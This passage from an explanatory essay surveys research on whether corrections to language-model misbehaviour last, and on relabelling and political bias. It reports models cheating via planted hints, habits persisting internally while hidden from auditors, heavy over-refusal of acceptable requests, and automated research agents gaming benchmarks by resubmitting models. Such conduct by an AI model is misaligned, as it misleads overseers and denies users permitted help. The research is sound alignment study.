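Unrelated training had less effect, and 6,000 examples of general reasoning hardly changed the rate of misaligned answers. The rate was less stable for a narrower habit. He and colleagues had taught another copy of the model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to the wrong answer. Counter-examples reduced the cheating rate from 70.3% to 5.9%, but the same reasoning examples then raised it to 11.1%.

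The researchers got more lasting results with a form of reinforcement learning that sometimes gives the model the start of a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. The reward came from an AI judge's scores. Misalignment fell to 1.0% and stayed below 2% even after training on 18,000 examples of insecure code. On a small Qwen model that followed hints, however, ordinary counter-examples held up better against heavy retraining, probably because they could target the exact cue.

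A correction can also seem to fade more than it has. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested several methods for making models less likely to follow cues in a prompt. After 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the corrected versions of Google's Gemma models lost 19% to 45% of the improvement, but the same fine-tuning also made the uncorrected model follow cues more often. Once the researchers subtracted that increase, the remaining loss for every method was too small to distinguish from chance. A developer who fine-tunes only the corrected model might wrongly conclude that the correction failed.

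### Whether training removes a habit or covers it

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that later training mostly covers what pretraining taught. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, with better predictions giving shorter files. In their idealised model, when a small new dataset disturbs the training, the loss of fit to each earlier dataset is inversely proportional to its size:

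change in fit to dataset ∝ 1 / size of dataset

If the pretraining data is a million times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens a million times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

They tested the idea on models trained with demonstrations, which are example answers for the model to imitate. In one experiment, they saved a model at several points during fine-tuning and compared training it forwards, on answers from a later version, with training it backwards, on answers from an earlier one. Training backwards gave a lower loss in every comparison, across three Llama models and three datasets. In the other experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models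 that had seen more safe examples became unsafe faster, as did larger models and those with more pretraining.

The second experiment doesn't fully separate a return to the pretrained state from learning the unsafe examples. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and Ji and colleagues didn't test the whole process from pretraining to alignment. The results of He and colleagues also suggest that dataset size alone doesn't determine how well a correction lasts, because methods given the same number of prompts and updates differed greatly.

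Other work supports a weaker claim, that a habit can disappear from a model's answers while remaining inside it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed a preference for owls through a series of models, each trained on number sequences from the one before. Between the first and tenth generations, the share of answers showing the preference fell from 55.6% to 21.1%. Measured against the original teacher, the signal that a probe detected in the models' internal activations fell only about a third to a half as much. An auditor who counted mentions of owls would therefore overestimate how much the preference had weakened.

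*Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) cites studies in which content that a model had apparently unlearned came back after harmless fine-tuning, and in which "forgotten" content was often only suppressed near the output. In the paper's own experiments, data could also leave a trace in the optimiser, the part of the training software that keeps running averages of past updates. Such a trace doesn't affect the model's answers at first, but does during later training on other data. A developer who removes bad examples and resumes the same run may therefore need to reset the optimiser too.

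A correction can remain in a model after it has lost much of its effect. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined corrections that edit a model's weights to push its activations in a chosen direction. Later fine-tuning undid much of the effect on behaviour but left the edit almost intact, apparently by working around it. Developers therefore need to test both the model's behaviour and its internals after each new stage of training.

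### Why labels go stale

When a company changes its policy, labels made under the old policy continue to reward the old behaviour. A label recorded without a reason doesn't show whether the labeller based it on the rule that changed.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI tried to avoid this problem. Instead of using a safety policy to collect labels, they divided it into statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward is

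R = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where r is the score from a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness, each φ is a probability or a combination of several, and each w is a weight. The team fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked AI-written sample answers in the order the policy required. This took a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the questions put to the grading model.

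If the policy changes, the developer can rewrite a statement or refit the weights without relabelling old pairs, but the chatbot still needs another round of reinforcement learning.

Mu and colleagues also tested the rules on a reward model trained partly on outdated safety labels. With the old labels alone, none of the chatbot's refusals were in the style the new policy wanted. Adding the rules raised the share to 75.2%, and a combined score for safety and usefulness rose from 87.7 to 94.2. They say needless refusals fell by 10% and safety also improved, but the columns for these two measures seem to be swapped in parts of their results table, so it isn't clear which improved more.

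Training with rules also compared well with training on newly collected human labels. In a human evaluation, a chatbot trained with the labels gave no unsafe answers but refused 15.3% of acceptable requests. The version trained with rules gave unsafe answers to 2.7% of requests and refused 3.0% of acceptable ones.

Developers have since applied the idea well beyond refusals, for example in the rubrics that Shan and Shao survey. A company can revise a rubric, or a document such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and have an AI judge make new scores or rankings, but the judge can still misinterpret the text. Mu and colleagues note that rules suit qualities a grader can easily check, and warn that AI graders may magnify their own biases.

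### Relabelling and collecting new labels

Relabelling works when the dataset already contains the right answer, but it can't add one that is missing. Movva and colleagues made a reward model much safer by reversing 1,000 labels from LMArena, and swapping labels reduced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2.

The first chatbot that Mu and colleagues trained with their own human labels refused every acceptable request in the evaluation, even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. Labellers had rated four answers to each prompt, but those answers included a bad refusal for only a third of the acceptable requests. Refusals therefore appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones. Most of the acceptable requests had no refusal to mark down, so relabelling wouldn't have helped. The team instead replaced one answer to each of those requests with a refusal from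 a list of about 50.

Collecting new labels avoids that limit but is slow. Mu and colleagues describe reviewing a sample of labels each week and writing new instructions when they found a gap. For example, they had asked for "diverse" answers and later had to explain what they meant. A clearer instruction improves only the labels that come after it, so the team may have to discard or redo earlier work. And developers often discover a problem only after reinforcement learning has finished.

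Labellers still draw on their own experience when they are given new instructions. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some labellers favoured answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users elsewhere. In a new round of political labelling, a labeller could similarly fail to notice that an answer assumes their own country's party divisions.

### The case for targeted correction

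The best evidence that corrections work comes from faults that a developer can define and measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception, prompt injection and social bias. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked its scores on several benchmarks. They shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

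The best methods improved results for all ten faults on benchmarks the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly kept working in longer conversations with an AI auditor. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, so most methods built their training data from the small model's own outputs. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO, on preference pairs that people hadn't labelled.

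An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers who proposed rival methods earned $150 an hour. On all seven faults for which people proposed ideas, the best AI method outperformed the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

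In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. Published training pipelines have used far more data, such as roughly 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3 and more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2. But those datasets were meant to teach much more than ten behaviours, and the early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training.

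These results suggest that a correction doesn't always need vast amounts of data or a complete account of the cause. The agents reduced sycophancy without tracing it to any label. But in two runs with the full set-up, the best methods for sycophancy closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the case where the work on relapse gives most reason for concern.

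Their method also depends on good benchmarks. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Some of the agents' methods (2.4%) involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but none of the reported results came from these attempts.

### What money doesn't buy

xAI could afford any of the five corrections, but a political lean differs from most of the ten faults in that people disagree about what the corrected model should do.

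OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a definition of political bias. OpenAI's evaluation of October 2025 measures five faults in an answer: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. Anthropic's evaluation of November 2025 compares a model's answers to matched requests from opposing political sides. It measures whether the model helps equally well with both requests, whether it acknowledges other views, and whether it refuses either request.

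The two definitions can lead to different judgements of the same answer. A model that writes equally strong essays for and against rent control, each for a user who asked for that side, would do well on Anthropic's comparison. If it then tells a third user that rent control is a bad idea, OpenAI's test would count that as a fault, but a comparison of the two essays would miss it. The Washington Post's method would classify that answer as right-leaning. Convovo's prompt forbade the balanced reply that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably prefer.

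Even-handedness can also conflict with accuracy. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" over its answer that right-wing violence in America tends to be more deadly. According to The Decoder, several studies support that claim. A developer could make the answer more neutral by leaving out the comparison, but users would then learn less about the evidence, and more labelling can't settle whether neutrality or accuracy matters more.

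A model's political lean is hard to measure, even with an agreed target, because it is spread over thousands of subjects and each test samples only a few. The Times used 41 questions and the Post about 30. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used two existing quizzes, with 62 and 16 questions, and called them an "imperfect proxy". A company that trains its model to do well on such a test may change the answers to those questions and little else, much as the agents' gains on a single benchmark didn't generalise.

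The graders may share the lean. OpenAI and Anthropic used language models to score the answers in their evaluations. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* found that GPT-4.1 was the most left-leaning model it tested, both in its own answers and in how it judged those of others. It also found Grok 4 to the right of most other models but still left of centre. If a developer uses a model like these to label the new preference pairs, the model's lean will affect the corrected chatbot. If the same model also grades the result, the test may not detect the lean. People with a wider range of views could do the labelling instead, but the developer would still have to decide how many people with each view to hire and what to do when they disagree.
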